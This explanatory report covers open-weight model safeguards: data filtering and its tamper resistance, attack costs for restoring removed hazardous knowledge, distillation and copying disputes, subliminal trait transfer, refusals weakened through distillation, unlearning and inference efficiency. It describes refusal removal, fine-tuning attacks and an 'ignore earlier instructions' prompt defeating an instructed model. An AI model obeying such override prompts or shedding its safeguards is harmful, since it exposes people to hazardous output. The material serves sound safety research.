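Filters also make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) criticises the *Deep Ignorance* filter for a precision of only 44% when it catches 98% of the target documents, so more than half of what it removes is harmless. The paper favours training methods that steer dangerous knowledge into a chosen set of weights, which the developer deletes before release. These methods can tolerate some mislabelled documents, and the developer keeps a complete version for trusted users. Tse and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated this separation only at small scale.

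The results for gpt-oss are less encouraging. OpenAI reused the filters it had built for GPT-4o and cut several biology datasets by about half. To measure the effect, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced. After removing the refusals from both models, they found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

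This contradicts *Deep Ignorance* less directly than it seems to. Halving a dataset leaves the other half, and a large model's training data may contain the same fact in many documents. The two OpenAI models also differed in other ways, whereas O'Brien and colleagues changed only the data. Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers may likewise gain little by training gpt-oss on the missing text. The result does show that readers can learn little from a developer's statement that it "filtered" the data unless the developer also reports how much it removed and tests the effect.

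### Newer tests at several sizes

Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the *Deep Ignorance* models, so it matters how size affects the results. The main follow-up experiments in 2026 used even smaller models, but each team trained several sizes, which gives some idea of the trend.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Filtering out individual medical tokens instead of whole documents did less damage to the models' knowledge of neighbouring subjects such as biology. At the largest size, the best token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computation, compared with about one 30th for document filtering. Both gaps widened as the models got larger. The token-filtered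 model was also easier to train to refuse medical questions than an unfiltered one, so removing a subject from the training data need not prevent refusal training.

Document filtering resisted attack much less well than token filtering. Restoring the largest model's medical ability took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, and 13 times as many after token filtering.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression to data filtering. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining on filtered data, they trained the model for one step to make some of the removed medical documents less probable. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model had to be trained on before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

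| Defence | 113 million weights | 224 million | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

(Figures are millions of tokens.)

Suppression made the largest model take 20 times as much training to restore as filtering alone, with little harm to its general ability. Still, one H100 can train a model of this size on the 2.09 million tokens needed in less than a minute.

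Filtering alone stopped working after 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning here, whereas the *Deep Ignorance* models resisted hundreds of millions. The most likely reason is that the two studies measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, which takes little text, while answering WMDP-Bio questions requires particular facts. The subjects and model sizes also differ, so a figure for tamper resistance is hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

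Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models trained on protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion weights. Larger models lost more of their ability with viral proteins, while their ability with other proteins hardly changed. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored nearly all of the lost ability. This took more computation for larger models, but even the largest needed only $47 to $79 of chip time.

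There is no general theoretical guarantee that a model will resist modification either. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) constructs a model that contains no information about the excluded data and still recovers the ability in a single training step. How quickly a model relearns depends on everything else in its weights, so a developer has to measure it.

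### What an attack costs

In *Deep Ignorance*, four attack runs took 17 hours on two H200 chips. Maiwald and colleagues calculate that one full run would cost about $50. A defence that resists ten times as much training as other defences may therefore add only tens of dollars to an attacker's costs. O'Brien and colleagues accept this point and note that anyone equipped to run 100 training steps can run thousands more at little extra cost.

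Larger models cost more to modify, but not enough to stop a determined group. Kimi K3 uses 15 times as many weights per token as the *Deep Ignorance* models, so training it on the same 305 million tokens would take about 15 times the computation, or roughly $750 at the same efficiency. The attacker would also have to rent enough chips to hold the model and know how to use them.

Good training data may be harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to produce, even though they are deliberately fairly harmless. Collecting accurate material on real weapons would take expertise that most attackers lack. The protein experiment was cheap partly because the researchers already had the sequences they had removed. As a precaution, O'Brien and colleagues did not publish the text their filter removed.

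Researchers haven't established how much data an attack needs or how good that data must be, and Casper and colleagues leave open whether this barrier is meaningful. Someone who already has the right documents can also put them in the prompt instead of training the model on them.

If one capable group restores the missing knowledge and publishes the resulting model, other people can download it as easily as they now download models with their refusals removed. Filtering protects best when every attacker has to restore the knowledge alone. A group that had built a dangerous model might well keep it private, in which case other attackers would still have to do the work themselves.

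## How distillation moves abilities from one model to another

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. It can give a small model much of a large model's skill at a task, and it can move skills from a hosted model into one that anyone can download. Developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. In 2026 it became the subject of a dispute between American AI companies and the Chinese rivals they accuse of copying them.

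### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name. Their models sorted images and sounds into fixed categories, but the arithmetic is the same for a language model choosing its next token. The model gives each possible answer i a score zᵢ, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

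The sum is over all possible answers. T is the temperature, normally 1, and a higher T makes the probabilities more even. Suppose a teacher classifies a photograph of a BMW and its logits for three possible answers are 4, 2 and 0.

| Answer | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 4 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Garbage truck | 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Carrot | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

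An ordinary label would identify the photograph only as a BMW. The teacher's probabilities also show that it looks more like a garbage truck than a carrot, and the student learns from many such comparisons how the teacher generalises. At temperature T = 1, the small probabilities hardly affect training, especially when the teacher is confident and gives wrong answers probabilities of one in a million or one in a billion. Doubling T in this example makes the carrot's probability more than five times larger.

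The student uses the same temperature during training, and the software adjusts its weights to reduce this loss:

loss = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

Here p stands for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's. The loss is lowest when p and q match. After training, the student's temperature returns to 1.

Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on a standard set of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors, and a smaller one trained on the correct labels made 146. When they also trained the smaller network to match the probabilities that the large one gave each digit, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. It still recognised 87% of the 3s in the test, and 98.6% after they corrected a single number that made it answer "3" too rarely. It had learned the shape from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network gave to images of other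 digits.

### Training on written answers

A student can also learn from text the teacher generates, without access to the teacher's weights or probabilities. The developer sends the teacher a large set of questions, keeps the good answers and trains the student on them by supervised fine-tuning. The two models can have different tokenizers and architectures, because only text passes between them. But the text contains only the token selected at each position, not the probabilities of the thousands of alternatives, so the student learns less from each example.

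The student trains on the teacher's text, but when it is used it has to continue its own. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) explains that small departures from the teacher's style add up over a long solution, until the student is working from a half-finished argument unlike any in its training. If a student has a 1% chance of leaving the teacher's path at each step, it has about a 63% chance of leaving it within 100 steps. To address this, the paper proposes having the teacher write several solutions and keeping those the student could plausibly have written. Even a correct solution may be useless for training if its steps are too unlike the student's own.

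### Scoring the student's own attempts

On-policy distillation avoids this mismatch by letting the student write the training text. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, describe a common version:

1. The student receives a prompt and writes a continuation.
2. The teacher processes that continuation and calculates, at every position, its own probabilities for the next token.
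3. The software compares the two models' probabilities and adjusts the student's weights to bring them closer.

At each position, the difference between the models is Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ ÷ pᵢ), where qᵢ is the probability the student gives to token i and pᵢ is the probability the teacher gives it. This mainly penalises the student for favouring tokens that the teacher considers unlikely. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.50 and the teacher gives it 0.05, that token adds 1.15 to the sum. If the two probabilities are reversed, it subtracts 0.12. The total is never negative, and it is zero when the models agree.

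This corrects the student where it goes wrong. It also gives more guidance than reinforcement learning, which typically assigns a single score to a whole attempt. The drawback is that the teacher must supply probabilities for text that another model wrote.

| Method | Who writes the training text | What the teacher supplies | Works with a typical hosted teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | Anyone | Probabilities for every possible token | No |
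| Written answers | The teacher | Text | Yes |
| On-policy distillation | The student | Probabilities for the student's text | No |

Hosted services normally return only generated text, sometimes with probabilities for a few tokens. A hosted teacher can still grade or correct a student's attempts in words, a rougher form of the same idea. Anyone who holds the teacher's weights can use all three methods indefinitely, without an account that the provider could close. Matching probabilities works best when both models share a tokenizer. For models from different families, Tang and colleagues compared only the tokens on which both tokenizers agreed.

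### DeepSeek's six students

The best-known public example is from January 2025, when DeepSeek released its 671-billion-weight reasoning model R1 and six small models that it had trained on R1's output. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company made the small models by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples, going through the data two or three times, and used no reinforcement learning afterwards.

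The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved on a single attempt. AIME and MATH-500 test mathematics, GPQA Diamond consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, 1.5 billion weights (Qwen) | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Student, 7 billion (Qwen) | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
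| Student, 8 billion (Llama) | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Student, 14 billion (Qwen) | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student, 32 billion (Qwen) | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, 70 billion (Llama) | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

DeepSeek's smallest student, with 1.5 billion weights, beat GPT-4o in mathematics and on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, where its rating was 954 and GPT-4o's was 759. DeepSeek called it remarkable that a model this small could outperform the best closed models, but GPT-4o was well ahead on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench. The starting model also mattered, since the 70-billion-weight Llama student was barely better than the Qwen student with less than half as many weights.

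DeepSeek then tested whether a model of 32 billion weights could do as well without a teacher. It trained the same Qwen base model by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, on problems in mathematics, programming and science. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME, 55.0% on GPQA Diamond and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench, and the distilled version beat it by 7 to 26 points. Distillation also used much less computing time. DeepSeek spent about 5,000 chip hours creating its fine-tuning data, compared with 101,000 on the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1. But distillation requires a teacher that has already been built, and DeepSeek concluded that going further would take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

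Those scores are nearly two years old. Hendriks's metro ticket machine is a 2026 example of distillation, since untuned Qwen models wrote its training examples. The 4-billion-weight student matched GPT-5.6 at 91.3%, but it had been almost as good before training, and larger students benefited less than smaller ones. Distillation helps most when the teacher is clearly better than the student at the task, and small models are now much better before distillation than they were in January 2025.

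### What students fail to learn

A student learns little about subjects that its training text leaves out. When Hinton and colleagues trained a student only on images of sevens and eights, it misread 47.3% of the digits in the full test, or 13.2% after a correction like the one for threes. Even that partial success depended on the teacher's probabilities, which contain far more hints about absent categories than written answers do. R1's base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and any set of 800,000 answers could cover only a small part of what it learned from them.

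DeepSeek's results suggest that distillation transfers methods better than rare knowledge. The smallest student got 86% of R1's score on MATH-500. On GPQA Diamond, where guessing scores 25%, it scored 9 points above chance, compared with 46 for R1. But GPQA questions are also harder. The student got just over a third of R1's score on AIME, which is also hard but needs little specialist knowledge, so difficulty accounts for some of the gap on GPQA.

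A student model's size also limits how much it can learn from its teacher. Hinton and colleagues found that very small students learned best at moderate temperatures. They took this as a sign that a student too small to copy everything learns better by ignoring the teacher's least likely answers.

Some of a teacher's skill may also lie outside its weights. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), the teacher was a model combined with a search procedure that explored many possible steps. Students fine-tuned on records of its work stayed close to the original model's accuracy and well below the teacher's. Neither increasing the records from 1,000 to 20,000 nor training for longer closed the gap. The experiments used artificial tasks, but they show that a student may be unable to replace a search with a single written answer, however many examples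 it sees.

### Students that outlive their teachers

Distillation gives a large released model's abilities a second way to persist, in smaller student models. R1's weights take up 671 GB at 8 bits each, far too much for a home computer. The smallest student takes up 3 GB at 16 bits per weight and will run on an ordinary laptop. It doesn't need R1 after training, so it would still work if every copy of R1 were deleted. Researchers were still testing the 70-billion-weight student on Finnish hospital records in 2026.

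Anyone who has saved the teacher's answers can train a newer and better base model on them years later, even if the teacher was a hosted model that its provider has since withdrawn.

Some of this transfer happens by accident. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the base model's training data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek says it did not add such answers deliberately.

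### Accusations of copying

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of deliberate, large-scale copying. Anthropic said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, breaking its terms of service and regional restrictions. It called distillation in general legitimate and widely used, but objected to competitors using it to acquire another laboratory's work cheaply.

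Accusations of distillation grew over the year. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million of Claude's responses, according to *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026). On 8 September, American government agencies published an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distillation, and Anthropic separately named seven laboratories (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*). At the end of that month, OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

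Closing accounts stops only some distillation. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Hacker News, lists less direct methods. Some laboratories allegedly passed their own customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and some bought transcripts from resellers. Buying conversations is harder to stop than direct querying, according to Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. The people who had those conversations may have been ordinary customers.

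China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims groundless on 9 September. It described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms, according to the state-run Global Times (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). In June the newspaper had quoted Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, accusing Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026). Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment. Neither the ministry's reply nor Tian's addresses the evidence about fraudulent accounts.

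Nobody has shown how much of Chinese open-weight models' progress comes from copying, and EconoTimes points out that the disclosures don't measure it. But 16 million exchanges are enough to matter. That is twenty times the 800,000 samples DeepSeek needed to train its student models, although the exchanges were spread across three companies and some were probably useless for training.

Other evidence suggests that copying can't be the whole explanation. DeepSeek raised R1-Zero's score on AIME from 15.6% to 77.9% by reinforcement learning, without worked solutions from a teacher. Its base model might already have learned something from OpenAI's answers on the web, so DeepSeek also used this method on a 7-billion-weight Qwen model released before OpenAI's first reasoning model. It scored 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary chat version. DeepSeek ran these experiments itself, on models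 from 2024 and early 2025.

Distillation probably saves a company that is catching up a good deal of time and money. Measuring exactly how much would require training the same model with and without the disputed answers, which only the accused companies could do. The American companies also have a commercial interest in the dispute, since they sell access to the models they say rivals are copying.

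### Traits that travel unseen

A student can pick up more from its teacher than the training text appears to contain. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment:

1. The researchers instructed a teacher to love a particular animal, such as cats.
2. They asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
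3. They discarded any reply that contained anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tuned a student on the remaining lists and asked it to name its favourite animal.

The student often named the teacher's animal, although it had trained only on numbers. Cloud and colleagues found this effect when the teacher and student came from the same starting model, but not when they had started from different random weights.

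An imaginary model with two weights, a and b, illustrates why it matters that the teacher and student start from the same weights. The sum a + b determines which numbers the model writes, and a alone determines its preference for cats. Both weights start at zero. Training the teacher to prefer cats raises a to 1, which also raises the sum from 0 to 1. A student with the same starting weights then learns to match the teacher's sum. Both weights affect the sum equally, so training raises each to 0.5, and the student acquires half of the teacher's preference for cats. In an unrelated model, the weights that control this preference may have no effect on numbers, so copying the teacher's numbers need not transfer the preference.

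Tang and colleagues found that sharing starting weights helps a great deal but is not necessary. They trained thousands of small students on number lists and counted those whose preference for the animal exceeded that of every comparison student. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% passed this test, with a typical gain of 35 percentage points. When the two started from different weights and saw their training data in a different order, 19% passed, with a typical gain of 0.8 points.

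On-policy distillation depended less on which models were paired. It passed on a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, and pairs that shared a starting model had no consistent advantage. The transfer was also easier to explain, because the teacher's probabilities could still favour the word "bear" even though Tang and colleagues had removed animal words from the text. When they excluded animal names from the comparison of probabilities, most of the effect disappeared.

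Filtering the text doesn't reliably prevent the transfer. In Tang and colleagues' Pythia models, artificial lists that matched only how often the teacher used each number still produced 40% to 92% of the effect. *The Balloon Effect* (2026) compared two teachers with different preferences and trained students only on the 12% of tokens where the teachers' predictions diverged. This preserved all of the transfer, while leaving those tokens out reduced it to 14% of its usual strength. A person reading the lists could not tell which numbers mattered.

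The effect can still be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the prompt began with the same standard instructions as in training, but in only 13% without them, close to the 9% of a model without this training. In their experiments, the effect also disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter. However, Tang and colleagues produced the effect in a small Pythia model by training all the weights, so adapters are not essential. Most of this research concerns favourite animals, so developers can't assume that more consequential traits spread as easily or as rarely.

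### Whether refusals survive

Weakened refusals can spread in the same hidden way. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, suppressed the refusals of two chat models and had them answer harmless questions. They then trained fresh copies of the same models on those answers and measured how much of the weakening had carried over:

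transfer = rise in the student's unsafe replies ÷ rise in the teacher's unsafe replies

In the most extreme case, the Qwen teacher's rate of unsafe replies rose from 4% to 92%. Its student's rate was 60%, compared with 6% for a student of the unmodified teacher. That difference of 54 percentage points is 61% of the teacher's 88-point rise. Llama-2 students were largely unaffected until their teacher had stopped refusing nearly all harmful requests, and then they took on 25% to 32% of its change. The test used only 100 harmful requests, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

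Distilling from an unmodified teacher can weaken refusals too. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, trained three small chat models on harmless instructions, with larger models from the same families as teachers. The table shows the share of harmful requests in the HarmBench test that each student complied with.

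| Student | Before training (%) | After fine-tuning without a teacher (%) | After distillation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 11.6 | 13.3 | 19.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 |

The middle column helps to separate the effect of the data from that of the teacher. Fine-tuning Qwen on the same instructions without a teacher raised compliance just as much, so the data explains the whole rise. For Llama and Gemma, the teacher seems to have added to the rise. In all three models, compliance rose less when the researchers trained without the formatting tokens that mark the turns of a conversation.

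*Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) reports that a student model gave unsafe replies to 23 of 50 harmful medical prompts before training on another model's answers, and to 43 afterwards. The paper calls this teacher model aligned, but the teacher itself gave unsafe replies to 33 of the 50 prompts, so it was a poor example of safe behaviour.

Anthropic warns that models distilled from Claude without permission are unlikely to keep its safeguards. Distillation does not copy the filters around a hosted model, because they run on the provider's servers. A distilled model learns to refuse only if its training data contains refusals, and a rival gathering useful answers has little reason to collect them. A developer who wants to pass refusals on can do so. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher refused nearly everything, including harmless requests, and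 on-policy distillation gave the student the teacher's safety behaviour without the excessive caution.

### Distilling after unlearning

Distillation can help remove knowledge from a model, because a student can fail to learn what doesn't appear in its teacher's output. Ordinary unlearning only hides knowledge, and a little fine-tuning brings it back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found that much of this hidden knowledge does not transfer to a new model trained on the unlearned model's output.

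Researchers first showed that a model's outputs alone are weak evidence that it has lost an ability. They trained one small model on English and Korean text, and another, the ideal, on English alone. They then trained two students to match the ideal model's probabilities almost perfectly. One student was the bilingual model, and the other started from random weights. When the researchers fine-tuned both students on Korean, the formerly bilingual one recovered the language quickly, while the other learned it about as slowly as the ideal model did. The two students had given nearly identical answers before this fine-tuning, so tests of their output could not have distinguished them.

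In practice a developer has no ideal model to copy, so Lee and colleagues applied three common unlearning methods to the bilingual model and distilled each resulting model into a new student model. All three students relearned Korean much more slowly than the unlearned models they came from, and some were nearly as slow as a model trained on filtered data. The researchers got similar results when they removed multiplication and division from a model that could also add and subtract, although one method worked less well because the teacher it produced had kept more of the unwanted skill.

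Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation:

starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

The student starts as the unlearned model itself when α is 0, and from scratch when α and β are both 1. Larger values of α made the removed ability harder to restore but required more training to repair the others. At the strongest setting, the student resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% as much computation. The method also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

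The results were less impressive on a real model. Lee and colleagues applied the method to the version of Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights, to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking. The knowledge became harder to restore, but the model's score on the MMLU test fell by 4.88%, and other methods achieved a similar balance between the two. The researchers suspect that they did too little distillation to repair the model, because they used text equal to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data. Developers who already plan to distil a large model into a smaller one could add unlearning beforehand with little extra computation.

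These findings are probably compatible with subliminal learning, in which students acquire traits that nobody can see in the text. A preference for cats probably alters the teacher's probabilities slightly even when the teacher is writing numbers, whereas well-suppressed knowledge hardly affects them. Another difference is that Lee and colleagues' fresh students shared no starting weights with their teachers.

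Distillation can also make unlearning withstand hostile prompts. *DUET* (2026) began with a model instructed not to answer questions about the Harry Potter novels. It scored 4.5 on such questions, but a prompt to ignore earlier instructions raised its score to 37.6, close to the original model's 40.0. After the researchers distilled the same behaviour into the weights, the prompt raised the score only from 6.0 to 7.3. This protects against someone who can only write prompts, but someone who can fine-tune the weights could still get around it.

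## How better software makes old weights cheaper and more capable

People can also make a released model cheaper to run and more capable without changing its weights. Faster inference software lowers the cost of each token but doesn't change the model's ability. Longer reasoning, repeated attempts and harnesses get better answers from the same weights, but each answer costs more because the model usually writes more. Cheaper tokens can therefore raise ability indirectly, because users can afford more attempts.

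### Why memory traffic limits speed

A model reads all the tokens of a prompt together, so each weight that the chip fetches from memory can serve hundreds of tokens. It then writes the reply one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch every active weight again for each token. Reading the prompt keeps the chip busy calculating, while writing the reply mostly keeps it waiting for memory, as Patel, Quilici and Shan explain in *InferenceX v2* (2026). For a single user, this sets a ceiling:

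tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Bandwidth is how much data the memory can deliver each second. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 GB at 16 bits per weight, so a graphics card with a bandwidth of 1,000 GB per second can produce at most about 62 tokens a second. At 4.5 bits per weight, the model takes up 4.5 GB and the maximum rises to about 222. The maximum is lower in long conversations, because the chip also has to fetch the stored results for all the earlier text.

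Real systems can run far below the speed that memory bandwidth allows. *InferenceX Articles*, from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, gives an example from August 2026. A server with eight NVIDIA B200 chips has a combined bandwidth of 64,000 GB per second. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5 needs about 21 GB of weights per token at 4 bits, which limits the server to about 3,050 tokens a second. The best result from conventional software in the firm's tests, on any hardware, was 256 tokens a second. Much of the lost time is spent starting and synchronising the thousands of small programs, called kernels, that make up each pass through the model.

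A newer program, TileRT, merges them into one kernel that stays on the chip. At 8 bits per weight, it reached 494 tokens a second on eight B200s, compared with 136 for the fastest conventional result at that precision. But it serves only one request at a time, and its developers have to adapt it to each new architecture, so in August it supported only a few models.

### Sharing the weights among users

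Batching lets many users share each fetch of the weights. The software collects their requests and calculates everyone's next token in a single pass. In the 16-bit example above, fetching the weights takes 16 milliseconds whether the pass produces one token or 32, so 32 users could together receive up to 2,000 tokens a second.

In practice, the extra calculation and the users' stored context slow each pass. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis measured, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each chip's total output from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200. The chip costs the same per hour either way, so faster service costs more per token, as Chen, Patel and Nishball point out in *InferenceMAX™* (2025). At the faster speed, each token would cost about 30 times as much. A company that serves an open-weight model to thousands of customers can therefore charge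 much less per token than a lone user would pay by renting the same chips.

Small batches help mixture-of-experts models less. DeepSeek-R1 selects eight of 256 experts per layer for each token, according to *Activation-Aware Balancing of Fused CPU and GPU Expert Execution* (2026). If it selected them at random for one token from each of 32 users, it would have to fetch about 163 different experts per layer, and each would serve only 1.6 tokens on average. Large services reduce this problem by spreading the experts over many chips and using much bigger batches.

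Batch size also depends on how much memory the users' context takes up. For the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, the stored results take about 131 kilobytes per token. Older software reserved enough memory for each user to have the longest conversation allowed. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, that is 1.07 GB per user, so 8 GB of spare memory holds seven conversations even if each is only 500 tokens long.

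The inference program vLLM popularised a better arrangement called paged storage. It allocates memory in small blocks, typically of 16 tokens, as each conversation grows, and records where each block is. The same 8 GB then holds nearly 120 of these short conversations. Requests that begin with the same text can also share the blocks that store it.

### Keeping experts in ordinary memory

Many models are too big for a graphics card's memory. *Apto* (2026) describes a common solution for mixture-of-experts models on personal computers. The software keeps some experts on the graphics card and the rest in the computer's ordinary memory, and the card and the main processor share the calculation.

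Ordinary memory is slow, but these models read only a small part of their weights for each token. Suppose the memory delivers 80 GB per second. At 4.5 bits per weight, a model that uses all of its 30 billion weights would have to read 17 GB for every token, which limits it to fewer than five tokens a second. Qwen3-30B-A3B is the same size but uses only about 3 billion weights per token, so its limit is about 47 tokens a second. Reading only some of the weights helps much less with Kimi K3, whose 104 billion active weights come to at least 55 GB per token. Even with enough memory to hold the whole model, it would generate under 1.5 tokens a second at this bandwidth.

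*A 35B Hybrid-Attention Mixture-of-Experts Model on a 6GB 2011 GPU* (2026) describes running a model with 35 billion weights on a 15-year-old graphics card. While the model reads the prompt, the software copies each layer's experts to the card, which is worthwhile because they then process hundreds of tokens. Copying them again for every new token would take too long, so the main processor generates the reply without moving them.

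Better scheduling also speeds up text generation. *HybriMoE* (2025) predicts which experts the model will use, fetches them early and balances the work between the two processors. In its developers' tests on three models, it generated text 1.7 times as fast as an earlier program that also divided the work.

### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding produces several tokens for each pass through a large model:

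1. A small draft model, or a few extra layers attached to the large one, quickly writes the next g tokens.
2. The large model processes all g tokens in one pass, as it would a prompt, and calculates its own probabilities at each position.
3. The software accepts a drafted token with probability min(1, p ÷ q), where p is the probability the large model gives it and q is the probability the draft model gave it.
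4. At the first rejection, the software discards the remaining draft and takes a replacement from the large model. If it accepts every token, the same pass supplies one more.

The acceptance rule and the way the software draws replacements together give every possible text the same probability it would have if the large model wrote alone. Unlike quantisation, speculative decoding therefore leaves a model's ability and refusals unchanged, apart from tiny differences in arithmetic.

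If the software accepts each drafted token with the same probability a, then:

expected tokens per pass = (1 − a^(g+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

At a = 0.8 and g = 4, each pass yields 3.4 tokens on average. Drafting eight tokens instead of four raises the average only to 4.3. With four drafted tokens but a poorer draft model (a = 0.5), the average is 1.9. If drafting each token takes 5% as long as a pass through the large model, the 3.4 tokens take 1.2 times as long as an ordinary pass, so generation is 2.8 times as fast.

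Drafting uses computing power that would otherwise sit idle while the chip waits for memory. Large batches leave little of it idle, so checking tokens that are then rejected takes capacity from other users' requests. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, found that on AMD's MI355X chip, drafting multiplied output at a given speed per user but tended to make results worse at the highest total output.

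Someone can also train a draft model long after the original release. NVIDIA reports that a new draft model for gpt-oss-120b raised each chip's output from 10,000 to 30,000 tokens a second, at 100 tokens a second per user. This is a vendor's comparison with earlier published results, so other software changes may account for part of the gain.

### What software alone has gained

The most useful measurements keep the model and the chip fixed while the software changes. MLPerf, a set of tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons, allows this when companies submit the same system in successive rounds. NVIDIA gives these figures for its GB300 system in two rounds six months apart, the second in April 2026.

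| Model and test | Earlier round (tokens per second per chip) | April 2026 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, server | 2,907 | 8,064 | 2.77× |
| DeepSeek-R1, offline | 5,842 | 9,821 | 1.68× |
| Llama 3.1 405B, server | 170 | 259 | 1.52× |
| Llama 3.1 405B, offline | 224 | 271 | 1.21× |

The server test requires answers within a time limit, while the offline test counts only total output. DeepSeek-R1 gained more than Llama in both, probably because programmers had had less time to work on large mixture-of-experts models. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports a further gain of up to 1.6 times from NVIDIA software in the September round. It does not name the model tested, so multiplying the two gains would be a mistake.

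SemiAnalysis runs its own benchmark, InferenceX (formerly InferenceMAX), which repeatedly tests popular open-source inference software on hundreds of chips. Its results vary widely. Patel and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 ran no faster on a server of H200 chips after four months, because the software was already close to the hardware's limit. On the newer B200, output roughly doubled at some speeds over a similar period. Shan and colleagues measured a gain of about 1.7 times in six weeks on the B200 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was released in April 2026.

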